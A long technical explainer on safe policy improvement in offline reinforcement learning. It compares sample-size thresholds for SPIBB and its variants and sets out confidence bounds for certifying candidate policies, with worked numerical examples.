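Action 4 has the highest estimated value, but the estimate rests on too few samples, so its probability stays at 0.2. The rule also leaves the probability of action 1 unchanged, even though that action looks bad, because its estimate is equally unreliable. A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rarely sampled action but not raise it. In the example, it drops action 1 and gives action 3 a probability of 0.8. This variant has no safety guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of the experiments.

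For the original rule, the theorem sets the admissible loss at

ζ = (4Vmax/(1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) × ln( 2|S||A|2^|S|/δ ) ) − estimated gain,

where the estimated gain is how much better the new policy performs than the baseline in the estimated model. Nobody knows this gain before running the method, and setting it to zero leads back to the threshold of 100 million. The improvement over the 2016 result is that only the pairs on which the policy changes need that many samples. If no pair has enough data, the method returns the baseline.

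The proof also assumes that the baseline policy collected the data. It treats a decision and the copied actions that follow it as one unit, and the data show the results of such a unit only if the baseline chose those actions.

### From linear to logarithmic growth

Since ln(2^|S|) is 0.69 × |S|, the SPIBB threshold grows almost in proportion to the number of states. This requires more data than necessary when each action can lead to only a few states. Wienhöft and colleagues remove the factor of |S| by turning every transition into a series of yes-or-no questions.

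In the gridworld, the first question might be whether the agent moved in the intended direction, which has probability 0.75. If not, the second question is whether it moved backwards, which has probability 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. If it didn't move backwards either, the third question is which side it slipped to, with probability 0.5 for each. The probability of slipping to a given side is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10, as in the original environment.

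Each question becomes an auxiliary state with at most two successors, so 2² = 4 replaces 2^|S|. The number of states rises to at most |S|²|A|, but this number appears only in the ordinary union bound. The auxiliary states carry no reward, no discounting and no choice of action, which means that every policy performs exactly as before. The new threshold is

N = ( 32Vmax² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ) × ln( 8|S|²|A|²/δ ).

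The transformation is used only in the proof, so users run SPIBB unchanged and take the guarantee from the new formula. With 4 actions, the new threshold is lower for any problem with at least 7 states. In the 100-state case, the logarithm falls from 78.3 to 16.4 and the threshold from 100 million to 21 million samples per pair. Wienhöft and colleagues say the saving is already a factor of 10 at around 100 states, but their formulas give a factor of 4.8 there and reach 10 at about 250 states.

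The proof seems incomplete because it does not separately bound the errors in the answers to later questions. It applies Weissman's inequality to the first question in each series and treats the auxiliary states as places where the policy follows the baseline. Later questions arise only after a "no", so they have fewer answers. Of 1,000 recorded moves, about 250 reach the second question and 200 the third. A full argument might change the constant.

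Wienhöft and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for cases with only two possible outcomes. They start from a uniform prior over the unknown probability and use the beta distribution to compute the interval that contains it with the required confidence. The table compares the thresholds, in millions of samples per state-action pair, for 4 actions and the same settings as before.

| Number of states | Petrik and colleagues | SPIBB | Two successors | Two successors, beta |
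|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 | 31.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 100.2 | 20.9 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 225 | 902 | 26.8 | 21.6 |

Increasing the number of states from 25 to 1,000 multiplies the SPIBB threshold by 28 but the best threshold by only 1.7. The first factor, 1.28 million, depends on accuracy and horizon. It is the same in the last three columns, and no change to the logarithm can remove it. Wienhöft and colleagues conclude that even with their tightest bound, a problem with 100 states needs over 10 million samples per pair, a requirement they call "infeasible in practice".

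### Thirty-two million in theory, twenty in use

Experimenters therefore ignore the formula and treat N∧ as a tuning parameter. They try several values and keep one that works.

For the 25-state gridworld, the SPIBB formula gives 32 million samples per pair, or 3.2 billion transitions in total. Laroche and colleagues used datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories. The baseline's performance of 0.4 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 18 steps (0.95^18 ≈ 0.4), so their largest dataset held roughly 180,000 transitions. The thresholds they tested included N∧ = 20.

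The theorem still holds at this threshold, but the bound is vacuous. With N∧ = 20, the L1 error e is 1.58 out of a possible 2, so the error term in the guarantee is 4 × 1.58/0.05 = 126. Returns in the gridworld lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline earns 0.4, so no policy can fall more than 0.4 below it. The error term does not drop below 0.4 until N∧ reaches about 2 million.

The same gap appears in reward-adjusted planning, a competing method proposed by Petrik and colleagues. It subtracts a penalty of κ/√N from the reward for each action, so that the policy avoids state-action pairs with little data. Laroche and colleagues put the theoretical value of κ at about 100 for their gridworld, but the method worked at 0.003, about 33,000 times smaller. At 0.004 the penalty kept the policy from approaching the goal, and at 0.002 the policy behaved as if there were no penalty.

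### What the experiments found

Laroche and colleagues repeated the gridworld experiment 100,000 times, each time generating a new dataset, training a policy with each method, and computing each policy's true performance. They report the average performance over all runs and over the worst 1% (1,000 runs). The second measure is closer to the purpose of safe policy improvement, because a method can do well on average but occasionally produce a terrible policy.

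Planning in the estimated model with no safeguard improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs performed far below the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets. Rarely sampled state-action pairs caused these failures. If a risky move appeared in the data only once and happened to succeed, its estimated probability of success was 1, and the planner built its policy around that move.

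SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except that it fell slightly below with low thresholds and only 10 trajectories. With a threshold of N∧ = 20, it was safe at every dataset size and close to optimal on the large ones. Reward-adjusted planning performed very well on average but failed catastrophically in some runs on small datasets. High-confidence policy improvement, the approach of Thomas and colleagues, was nearly safe but gained less.

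Robust planning, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance over all plausible models, did worst. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never headed for the goal. In theory, a safety test should have rejected such policies, but the test relies on the same kind of bounds as SPIBB and rejected every policy in these experiments, so Laroche and colleagues reported the results without it. With the test, the algorithm returned the baseline until the dataset exceeded 50,000 trajectories.

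Further experiments identified conditions under which SPIBB fails or is a poor choice:

- **Data from another policy.** When a uniformly random policy collected the data, SPIBB was not completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 trajectories or fewer. It still beat its competitors.
- **A bad baseline.** On randomly generated environments with a poor baseline, planning without safeguards was both better on average and safer. SPIBB held on to the bad policy for too long on small datasets.
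- **A very good baseline.** With a baseline close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs, and they too became slightly unsafe when N∧ was too low.
- **Continuous states.** In a simulated helicopter task, exact counts are impossible because no state occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues replaced them with a measure of how many similar states the data contain, and used a neural network. With datasets of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, a threshold of 1 was enough to improve the average, but the worst 10% of runs improved only from a threshold of 8.

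These results are good evidence that SPIBB works on problems like the ones tested, with far less data than the theorem requires. They do not show that 20 samples are enough elsewhere, because the experiments cover only one gridworld and one family of random environments. The theorem covers every environment with 25 states and 4 actions, including the hardest ones.

Tuning is also difficult without a simulator. Laroche and colleagues could see which thresholds were safe because they could repeat the whole procedure 100,000 times in a simulator. A hospital has one dataset and no simulator, so it would have to borrow a threshold from another problem. This is risky, since the penalty of 0.003 worked well on the gridworld but was clearly unsafe on the random environments.

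Wienhöft and colleagues tested their bounds while avoiding the huge numbers. They took a hand-picked SPIBB threshold, calculated the loss it guarantees, and found the lower threshold for which their own formulas guarantee the same loss. They then ran SPIBB with both thresholds, 1,000 times for each dataset size, on the gridworld and two other environments with 25 and 376 states. On the gridworld, the threshold from the beta bound led to improvement with about half as much data as the hand-picked one needed.

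The two-successor formula reduces a threshold of 20 to 11, and the guaranteed loss is 126 in both cases. The comparison therefore shows that lower thresholds speed up learning and remained reliable on these three problems. It does not test whether the guarantee is accurate, because almost any threshold would satisfy such a loose bound.

### Softer limits and unknown baselines

With a cut-off of 20 samples, SPIBB keeps an action's probability fixed if the action has 19 samples and lets it change freely if it has 20. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces this cut-off with an error budget. It multiplies the size of the change in each action's probability by the error for that action, and the sum of these products in each state must not exceed a limit ε. The error shrinks as 1/√N, so an action's probability can change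 more when the action has more samples.

Their first theorem avoids the factor 2^|S| because it covers only a single step of improvement, which relies on the estimated values of one fixed policy, the baseline. The logarithm contains 2|S||A|/δ, and the theorem guarantees a loss of at most εVmax/(1 − γ).

In the 100-state case, allowing a loss of 0.1 gives a budget of 0.005. Moving all the probability from one action to another changes the two probabilities by 2 in total and requires about 2.9 million samples of each action. Moving only 0.1 of the probability requires about 29,000 of each. That is still a lot of data, but guaranteeing a small change takes far less than guaranteeing a large one, which was also the idea behind conservative policy iteration.

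A second theorem covers repeated improvement steps, but it also assumes that the average error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the current error. At γ = 0.95, the error can grow by at most about 5%. Suppose an action with 1,000 samples leads equally often to four states that nothing else reaches. Each state then has about 250 visits, so even if the baseline always takes the same action there, the error doubles and breaks the assumption. Wienhöft and colleagues, citing later work by Scholl and colleagues, note that the assumption rarely holds. In experiments, the soft version did better than SPIBB both on average and in safety, but for most problems no theorem supports this result.

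Both methods need to know the baseline policy, and records of human decisions, such as doctors' prescriptions, do not include one. Simão and colleagues estimate it by counting how often each action occurs in each state. They prove that this adds at most

(2Rmax/(1 − γ)) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

to the admissible loss, where Rmax is the largest reward in one step and N is now the number of trajectories. The estimate also adds 2δ′ to the failure probability. For the 25-state gridworld with δ′ = 0.05, keeping the extra loss to 0.1 takes 25 million trajectories, and with 10,000 trajectories the extra loss is 5, which is again vacuous. Their experiments found little difference between using the estimated baseline and the real one.

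### Sharing samples between states

Prior knowledge of the environment can also reduce the amount of data required. In a gridworld with a slippery floor, for example, the probability of slipping may be the same on every square. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the samples from all state-action pairs that have the same unknown probabilities. The user has to specify which pairs these are but does not need to know the probabilities.

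In their version of the 25-state gridworld, all 100 state-action pairs share one parameter, so a threshold of 200 means 200 moves anywhere on the grid instead of 200 for each pair. Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100, in line with the hundredfold increase in samples per pair. It would likewise reduce the theoretical requirement from the two-successor formula from 17.4 million samples for each pair, or 1.7 billion transitions, to 17.4 million transitions in total.

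Engelen and colleagues also discard some actions before looking at any data. No optimal policy takes an action whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. Removing such actions cut the data requirement by a factor of about 100 on two benchmarks, a taxi task and a version of Pac-Man, and had no effect on the other three. A more exact form of pruning was impractical. One solver took six hours to establish that a single action could not be removed, and another stopped without an answer after twelve hours.

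Pooling can make the worst runs worse, because an unlucky estimate affects every pair that shares it. Over 1,024 repetitions, the worst results on three benchmarks fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. On one of them, a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem and kept most of the savings.

Engelen and colleagues point out that all these losses stayed within the guaranteed limit, but the limit was too loose for this to be a real test. In the rock-paper-scissors game, it was 41.36 points at a threshold of 200 and 19.09 at 1,000. A player can win or lose at most one point per round, so no two policies can differ by more than 40 points over the whole game. The opponent picks one move with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.3 each. If this bias is equally strong after every move,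 the player's expected score per round is always between −0.1 and 0.1, so no policy can be more than 4 points worse than another.

Their paper also prints the two-successor threshold with ζ in the denominator instead of ζ². At ζ = 0.1, the printed formula gives a tenth of the sample size the theorem requires.

### Adding a shield

Galesloot and colleagues use the smallest thresholds. Their shield blocks actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state, and they set N∧ at 3 in three of their benchmarks and at 7 in the fourth. The largest benchmark, another version of Pac-Man, has about 118,000 states. For a problem of that size, with returns of at most 1 and the same settings as before, the SPIBB formula would give about 105 billion samples per pair, and the two-successor formula would give 39 million.

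The shield needs far fewer samples. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to place an interval around each estimated transition probability, then uses the worst-case values within those intervals. One benchmark has 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states for each state-action pair, so the union bound covers 800 probabilities. With a failure probability of 0.1, an interval of ±0.1 requires 484 samples of a pair. After three samples the interval is ±1.27, which excludes no probability, so the shield must use the worst case for any pair that has only just passed the SPIBB threshold.

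In 1,000 runs per setting, shielded SPIBB generally did better than the ordinary version on small datasets, and their performance converged as the data grew. On Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs were better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the shielded policies learned from little data avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

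Unlike SPIBB, the shield requires the user to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The guarantee also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes the test. If none does, the implementation allows the actions that come closest, and the guarantee no longer applies. The permitted risk was 1% in Pac-Man and 20% in the other three benchmarks. This risk is counted from the current state onwards and assumes the safest possible choices afterwards.

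Shielded SPIBB guarantees improvement over a shielded version of the baseline, which may perform better or worse than the original. In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew because narrower intervals made more of the risky actions acceptable under the fixed limit.

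## How much does the choice of confidence bound change the number?

Testing a single candidate policy takes far less data than SPIBB, and how much less depends on the inequality the test uses. In this section's running example, three standard formulas require 3,745, 820 and 68 trajectories for the same returns.

### The task

The test starts from n independent estimates of the candidate's performance, one from each trajectory. Each estimate is a return, weighted by importance sampling if the behaviour policy collected the data. From these n numbers, a formula computes a lower confidence bound L that satisfies

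Pr( L ≤ ρ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ρ is the candidate's true performance. The website approves the candidate if L is at or above the floor it has set, so a candidate below the floor passes with probability at most δ.

Most formulas subtract a margin from the sample mean. If the floor is 0.28 and the candidate's returns average 0.30, the candidate passes the test only when the margin is at most 0.02. A good policy therefore needs more data to pass under a formula with wider margins. In the running example, returns lie between 0 and 1 with a variance of 0.01 (standard deviation 0.1), and δ is 0.05. The question is how many trajectories it takes to bring the margin down to 0.02.

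### Using the variance

For returns between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives

L = mean − b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With b = 1, the margin reaches 0.02 at 3,745 trajectories. The formula uses only the mean of the data, so its margin is the same whether the returns cluster tightly around 0.30 or are a mixture of zeros and ones.

An older result, Bennett's inequality, takes the variance V into account. Its margin is √(2V ln(1/δ)/n) + b ln(1/δ)/(3n), which reaches 0.02 at 240 trajectories. The difficulty is that nobody knows the true variance. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced it with the sample variance Vₙ:

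L = mean − √( 2Vₙ ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Both changes to the formula come from having to estimate the variance. The proof splits δ in half, to cover an error in the mean and an error in the standard deviation, which turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ). The true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by at most b√(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)), and substituting this into Bennett's inequality adds a term of 2b ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Adding its coefficient of 2 to the existing 1/3 gives 7/3.

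The empirical Bernstein bound needs 820 trajectories in the running example. At that sample size, more than half of its margin (0.0105 out of 0.02) comes from the last term, which depends on the range and not on the variance. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) mentions a later refinement that changes n − 1 to n in that term. The example still needs 820 trajectories with this change.

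The empirical Bernstein bound loses its advantage over Hoeffding's inequality when the variance is large. If half the returns are 0 and half are 1, the variance is 0.25, and empirical Bernstein requires about 5,440 trajectories, compared with 3,745 for Hoeffding.

Constants can also cancel the benefit of using the variance. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), includes a bound that divides the data into groups and takes the median of the group means. It also uses the sample variance but has a factor of 192 under the square root. In the running example, it needs about 25,000 trajectories, nearly seven times as many as Hoeffding's inequality.

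The smallest of the three opening figures, 68 trajectories, comes from treating the sample mean as normally distributed, which makes the margin 1.645 standard errors. This is an approximation, with no guarantee for any particular n.

### What importance weights do to the range

The running example has so far assumed that returns cannot exceed 1, but importance-weighted returns can. In the website example, each page with advert A contributes a factor of 1.6, so a visitor who sees it on all ten pages gets a weight of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110.

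If the largest possible weighted return rises to 100 while the variance stays at 0.01, Hoeffding's requirement rises from 3,745 trajectories to about 37 million. Empirical Bernstein's rises less, from 820 to about 46,000, because the range appears only in a term that shrinks as 1/n. The normal approximation still requires 68 trajectories.

Keeping the variance fixed isolates the effect of the range, but real weights also increase the variance. If every ten-page session had a return of 0.3, the weighted returns on this website would have a variance of about 1.9, and even the normal approximation would require about 12,600 trajectories. A better inequality cannot remove this part of the data requirement, because it comes from the mismatch between the two policies.

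A bound that uses only the sample mean has a problem that no cleverer proof can fix. Phan and Learned-Miller (2026), in *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers*, give the tightest lower bound of this kind for returns that are never negative but have no upper limit. It is

L = n × mean × ( 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n) ).

At δ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 5% of the sample mean, whether n is 100 or 10,000. A mean of 0.30 gives a bound of 0.015. The sample mean alone is not enough to rule out a policy that earns almost nothing except on very rare trajectories with enormous weights, so a useful bound also has to depend on how the individual returns are distributed.

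### Discarding the upper tail

Anderson's bound, from 1969, does this by using the whole sorted sample. If z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ zₙ are the sorted returns and z₀ = 0, then

L = zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) × min{ 1, i/n + √( ln(2/δ)/(2n) ) },

with the sum running from i = 0 to n − 1. The square root is an allowance for the difference between the observed distribution and the true one. In effect, the formula replaces the highest returns with zeros, up to a fraction of the sample equal to the allowance, and then takes the mean. With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, it replaces the top 4.3%.

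This formula uses the largest observed return, not the largest possible one. If the returns in the running example follow a bell curve around 0.30, Anderson's bound needs about 1,230 trajectories whether the largest possible return is 1 or 100. However, the bound requires the estimates to be identically distributed as well as independent, so all the trajectories have to come from a single behaviour policy. Hoeffding's bound and Maurer and Pontil's bound also allow data from several policies.

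Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, combined the strengths of Anderson's and Maurer and Pontil's bounds. They cap every weighted return at a threshold c, so that a return of 250 counts as 100 if c = 100. Capping can only lower the mean, which means that a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. Capped returns lie between 0 and c, and the empirical Bernstein bound applies to them with c in place of b:

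L = capped mean − √( 2V_c ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V_c is the sample variance of the capped returns. The paper also gives a general version in which each trajectory has its own threshold.

If the threshold c is too low, it discards too much of the return, and if it is too high, the range is still too wide. The best value depends on the data, but the proof requires c to be chosen without using the returns that go into the formula. Thomas and colleagues therefore choose c with a twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound with the rest. In the running example, a threshold of 1 reduces the requirement from 46,000 to about 860 trajectories, provided that hardly any weighted returns exceed 1.

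Bottou and colleagues independently developed a similar method in 2013. It sets the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the same data and discards everything above it. Thomas points out that this violates the requirement that the range be fixed, so the result is only approximate.

### Four bounds on the same 100,000 trajectories

Thomas and colleagues compared these bounds on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They collected 100,000 trajectories of up to 20 steps with a mediocre behaviour policy and used them to evaluate an improved candidate policy. The weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, while the largest possible was over a billion.

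| Bound | 95% lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
| Capped returns | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Performance on this problem always lies between 0 and 1, so the two negative bounds are vacuous. Solving their formulas for the range gives about 1.5 billion in both cases. With that range, empirical Bernstein would need about 350 billion trajectories to match the capped bound's margin of 0.037, and Hoeffding's inequality would need about 2.5 × 10²¹. The best threshold was near 100, well below the largest observed return.

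The other test used a simulator of a Fortune 50 company's website, fitted to real visitor data. The policy chose between two classes of advert at each of up to 20 steps, and visitors clicked on about 0.38% of the adverts. The behaviour policy received about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate about 0.086, a true improvement of 12%.

With 2 million trajectories, the capped bound put the candidate at 0.077 or more, just enough to certify an improvement. Thomas and colleagues remark that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. With 5 million trajectories, the bound rose to 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million trajectories.

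These are simulated results for two pairs of policies, and the size of the differences would change with the pair. When the range is enormous, the ranking of Hoeffding's bound and Maurer and Pontil's bound follows from their formulas. Anderson's bound could beat the capped bound on other data, since its performance varies with the distribution.

### Approximate bounds

Student's t-test turns the normal approximation into a usable formula by replacing the true variance with the sample variance:

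L = mean − t × √(Vₙ/n),

where t is the 1 − δ percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 1.667 for n = 70, the number of trajectories required in the running example. The formula assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. By the central limit theorem this becomes more accurate as n grows, if the returns have a finite variance.

The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the sample mean from the data instead of assuming its shape. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version draws n returns at random from the sample, with replacement, and records their mean. It repeats this 2,000 times and sorts the means. A simple bootstrap would take the 100th smallest mean as the 95% lower bound, but BCa uses a slightly different position in the list to correct for bias and skewness. It estimates the bias from the share of resampled means that fall below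 the original mean, and the skewness from how the mean changes when it leaves out each return in turn.

Neither method uses the largest possible return. Thomas and colleagues' policy improvement algorithm can run with any of these bounds. In the paper that presents it, they call a method "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption of this kind. They argue that such an assumption may matter less than the one all the bounds share, that the environment does not change over time. They also note that medical researchers commonly use BCa.

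To measure how often the bounds fail, they drew samples from a gamma distribution with a mean of 100 and a long upper tail. For sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, they computed 95% lower bounds in 100,000 trials and counted how often the bound exceeded the true mean, which should happen in at most 5% of trials. The capped bound made no errors at any sample size. BCa's error rate stayed around 5% throughout. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew. When Thomas repeated the test with a million trials and samples as small as five, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

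The absence of errors shows that the capped bound wastes a lot of data on this distribution, since a bound that used its whole error allowance could have had a much smaller margin. The test is weaker evidence that BCa is reliable for importance sampling. Thomas and colleagues chose the gamma distribution because it resembles weighted returns, but the largest of 100,000 draws from it would be about seven times the mean, while the largest return in the mountain car data was more than 1,600 times the mean.

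### When approximate bounds fail

A long upper tail is also a favourable case for a lower bound. Most small samples miss the rare high returns, so their mean is too low and the bound is conservative. A long lower tail is the dangerous case, where a policy usually does well but occasionally fails badly.

If a treatment policy has a return of 1 for 99% of patients and 0 for the other 1%, its performance is 0.99 and its variance is 0.0099, almost the same as in the running example. A sample of 70 patients has a 49% chance of containing no failures. Every return is then 1, the sample variance is 0, and the t-test gives a lower bound of exactly 1. BCa does no better, since resampling a list of ones produces only ones. The bound is therefore wrong about half the time instead of the intended 5%. With 299 patients, the t-test is still wrong about 20% of the time, because a sample with a single failure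 also produces a bound above 0.99.

The exact bounds remain correct here. After 70 successes in a row, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.854 and empirical Bernstein gives 0.875. These bounds require extra data that seems unnecessary in easier cases, but part of it protects against failures that have not yet appeared in the sample.

Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, found the same weakness in simulations. They studied upper bounds, for which the harmful skew is in the opposite direction. The t-test exceeded its permitted error rate on small samples from a right-skewed distribution, and even from a uniform one. They also describe a skewed distribution for which the mean of 80 observations is still visibly non-normal, despite the common rule of thumb that 30 are enough.

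### Tighter bounds for small samples

For a long time, researchers had to choose between these approximations and exact bounds that required at least ten times as much data. Several newer bounds hold for every n but have smaller margins.

The bound that Phan and colleagues propose is at least as tight as Anderson's for every sample. Versions of Anderson's bound with a slightly smaller allowance than the one above are at least as tight as Hoeffding's at the usual confidence levels. The new bound has no simple formula, so a computer simulates thousands of possible positions of the sample within the true distribution and finds the most extreme mean compatible with each. This takes a few seconds for 50 observations.

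Phan and colleagues' bound improves on Anderson's by using both ends of the range of returns. With weighted returns, the upper end may be a billion, and a lower bound then loses most of this advantage. Phan and colleagues name safe reinforcement learning as an application, but their method is more useful when the data come from running the candidate policy on visitors and returns are at most 1.

Phan and Learned-Miller later generalised the idea. Every valid bound ranks samples from worse to better, and they show how to define the tightest bound that keeps a given ranking. Applied to Hoeffding's inequality, for example, their method gives a bound at least as tight for every sample. Computing the new bound exactly can take a lot of computation, so they use an optimisation program to calculate a slightly looser version. This version may not always improve on the original bound.

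### Betting against a low mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive bounds from a gambling game. To test whether the candidate's performance could be as low as m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the returns will average more than m. After each return X, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(X − m),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing X. If the true mean is m or less, the game is fair or unfavourable, and the expected amount of money never exceeds 1. The chance of ending with 20 units or more is then at most 1/20. If the gambler does reach 20, the test rejects m at δ = 0.05. The lower bound L is the smallest m that the test does not reject.

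In the running example, the right bet for testing m = 0.28 when the returns average 0.30 is about λ = 1.9. On a typical run, the gambler's money then grows by about 2% per trajectory and reaches 20 after about 150 trajectories. In practice, the right bet has to be estimated from the data as it arrives, which takes some extra trajectories.

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of the same betting game. These intervals are loose because they correspond to poor bets. In simulations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that bets that adapt to the data gave much narrower intervals than either.

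A lower bound based on betting needs no upper limit on the weighted returns, because a gambler who bets at most 1/m cannot lose more than they have, however large X turns out to be. The returns also do not have to be independent, as long as each has the same expected value given the earlier ones, so a team can change the behaviour policy in response to past results. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also provide versions that allow a team to check the data repeatedly.

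The early betting intervals remained wider than the normal approximation even on very large samples. In the running example, the betting interval requires 150 trajectories, more than twice the 68 required by the normal approximation. *STaR-Bets* (2025) narrowed the gap for sample sizes fixed in advance by recalculating the bets as the sample runs out.

In *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026) worked out the best bet for normally distributed data, given the money still needed to reach the final threshold and the number of observations left, and applied that rule to bounded data. The resulting interval is valid for every n, and its width approaches that of the normal approximation as n grows. On all nine distributions they tested, it was narrower than the STaR-Bets interval once the sample was large enough. A variant that randomizes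 the final threshold is narrower still, but two analysts with the same data could then reach different decisions.

### Gaffke's bound

In 2005 the statistician Norbert Gaffke proposed a bound that performed remarkably well in simulations, but nobody could prove that it was valid. Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, supplied the proof in July 2026. The bound is simple to compute:

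1. Add a single zero to the n returns.
2. Draw n + 1 random weights that sum to 1, by generating n + 1 independent exponential random numbers and dividing each by their total.
3. Compute the weighted average of the n + 1 values.
4. Repeat many times and take the 5th percentile of the averages as the 95% lower bound.

This resembles the bootstrap, but the added zero represents low returns that the sample may have missed. For the treatment policy with 70 successes in a row, the bound is 0.958, compared with 1 from the t-test and 0.875 from empirical Bernstein. When every return is either 0 or 1, the bound matches the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact method for proportions.

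Gaffke's bound also needs no upper limit on the returns. If the returns in the running example follow a bell curve around 0.30, the bound reaches a margin of 0.02 after about 100 trajectories. The table below compares Gaffke's bound with the others on the same returns, when the largest possible return is 1 and when it is 100.

| Bound | Valid for every n? | Trajectories, limit of 1 | Trajectories, limit of 100 |
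|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | yes | 3,745 | 37 million |
| Anderson | yes | 1,230 | 1,230 |
| Capped returns | yes | 860 | 860 |
| Empirical Bernstein | yes | 820 | 46,000 |
| Gaffke | yes | 100 | 100 |
| Student's t | no | 70 | 70 |

Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) prove in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that the width of Gaffke's interval matches that of the normal approximation in the limit. The interval stays as narrow as possible, to a first approximation, even when δ shrinks as the sample grows. It was the shortest in all their simulations. They also show that it is not quite optimal, but their improvements make little practical difference. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides Python and R packages for computing the interval and compares it with eight others on samples of up to 30.

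The proof requires independent returns, so a team that adapts its behaviour policy to earlier results should use a betting bound instead. According to *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026), when the returns have different means, the guarantee covers the largest of those means and not their average. If visitors gradually lose interest in the adverts during a month of data collection, the bound applies to the candidate's performance on the best day of that month.

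In the running example, an exact guarantee requires about 30 extra trajectories with Gaffke's bound and more than 3,600 with Hoeffding's inequality. Gaffke's bound may need more than that when importance-weighted returns have very long tails. The results about its width describe what happens as n grows, and in the mountain car data even 100,000 trajectories can contain very few of the large weights that determine the mean.

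## How much data did methods that test each candidate policy need?

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, is an algorithm that both finds a candidate policy and checks it with a confidence bound. On mountain car, it improved the policy with 900 trajectories and an exact bound. Conservative policy iteration required 1.45 million trajectories for a single update in the earlier worked example. The newer algorithm needs less data partly because its guarantee is weaker, as it may return no policy at all.

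### One search and one test

The user supplies recorded trajectories, a failure probability δ and a performance floor. The algorithm searches for candidate policies with a fifth of the trajectories (the training set) and tests them with the rest (the test set). Given 1,000 recorded visits to the website, it would use 200 to search and 800 to test.

The search can consider any number of policies but must choose one candidate. The algorithm then uses the 800 test trajectories to compute a lower confidence bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the performance floor, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

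For each policy it considers, the search uses the 200 training trajectories to predict the lower bound that the test will compute from 800. The policy's score is its predicted performance if the predicted bound is at or above the floor, and the predicted bound otherwise. The search picks the policy with the highest predicted performance among those likely to pass, or the one closest to passing if none is likely to. Errors in these predictions increase the amount of data needed but do not reduce safety, since the test does not rely on the predictions.

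With few training trajectories, the search tends to overfit, finding a policy that looks excellent on the training set but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing policies, as in conservative policy iteration, with weight α on the new policy and 1 − α on the initial one. If α = 0.5 and the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4, the mixture must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

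The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts, searches on all but one, and scores the result on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and keeps the α with the best average score.

### Refusal instead of a fixed sample size

The algorithm has no minimum sample size because the lower bound is valid for any number of trajectories. With few trajectories, the margin is wide and the candidate fails the test.

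With 50 trajectories, for example, the test set contains 40, and the capped-return bound uses two of these to choose its threshold. On the remaining 38, with returns scaled from 0 to 1, the part of the bound's margin that does not depend on the variance is at least 0.23, so a candidate that beats the floor by less than 0.23 on the test data cannot pass. With 900 trajectories, that part can be as small as 0.013.

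The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure approves a bad policy. Thomas warns in his dissertation that it does not make each approved policy good with probability 1 − δ. Suppose 1,000 websites run the algorithm with δ = 0.05, and the search produces a bad candidate for 900 of them. On average, up to 45 of the bad candidates may pass. If 45 do, and half of the 100 good candidates also pass, then 45 of the 95 approved policies are bad, although only 4.5% of the websites approved a bad policy.

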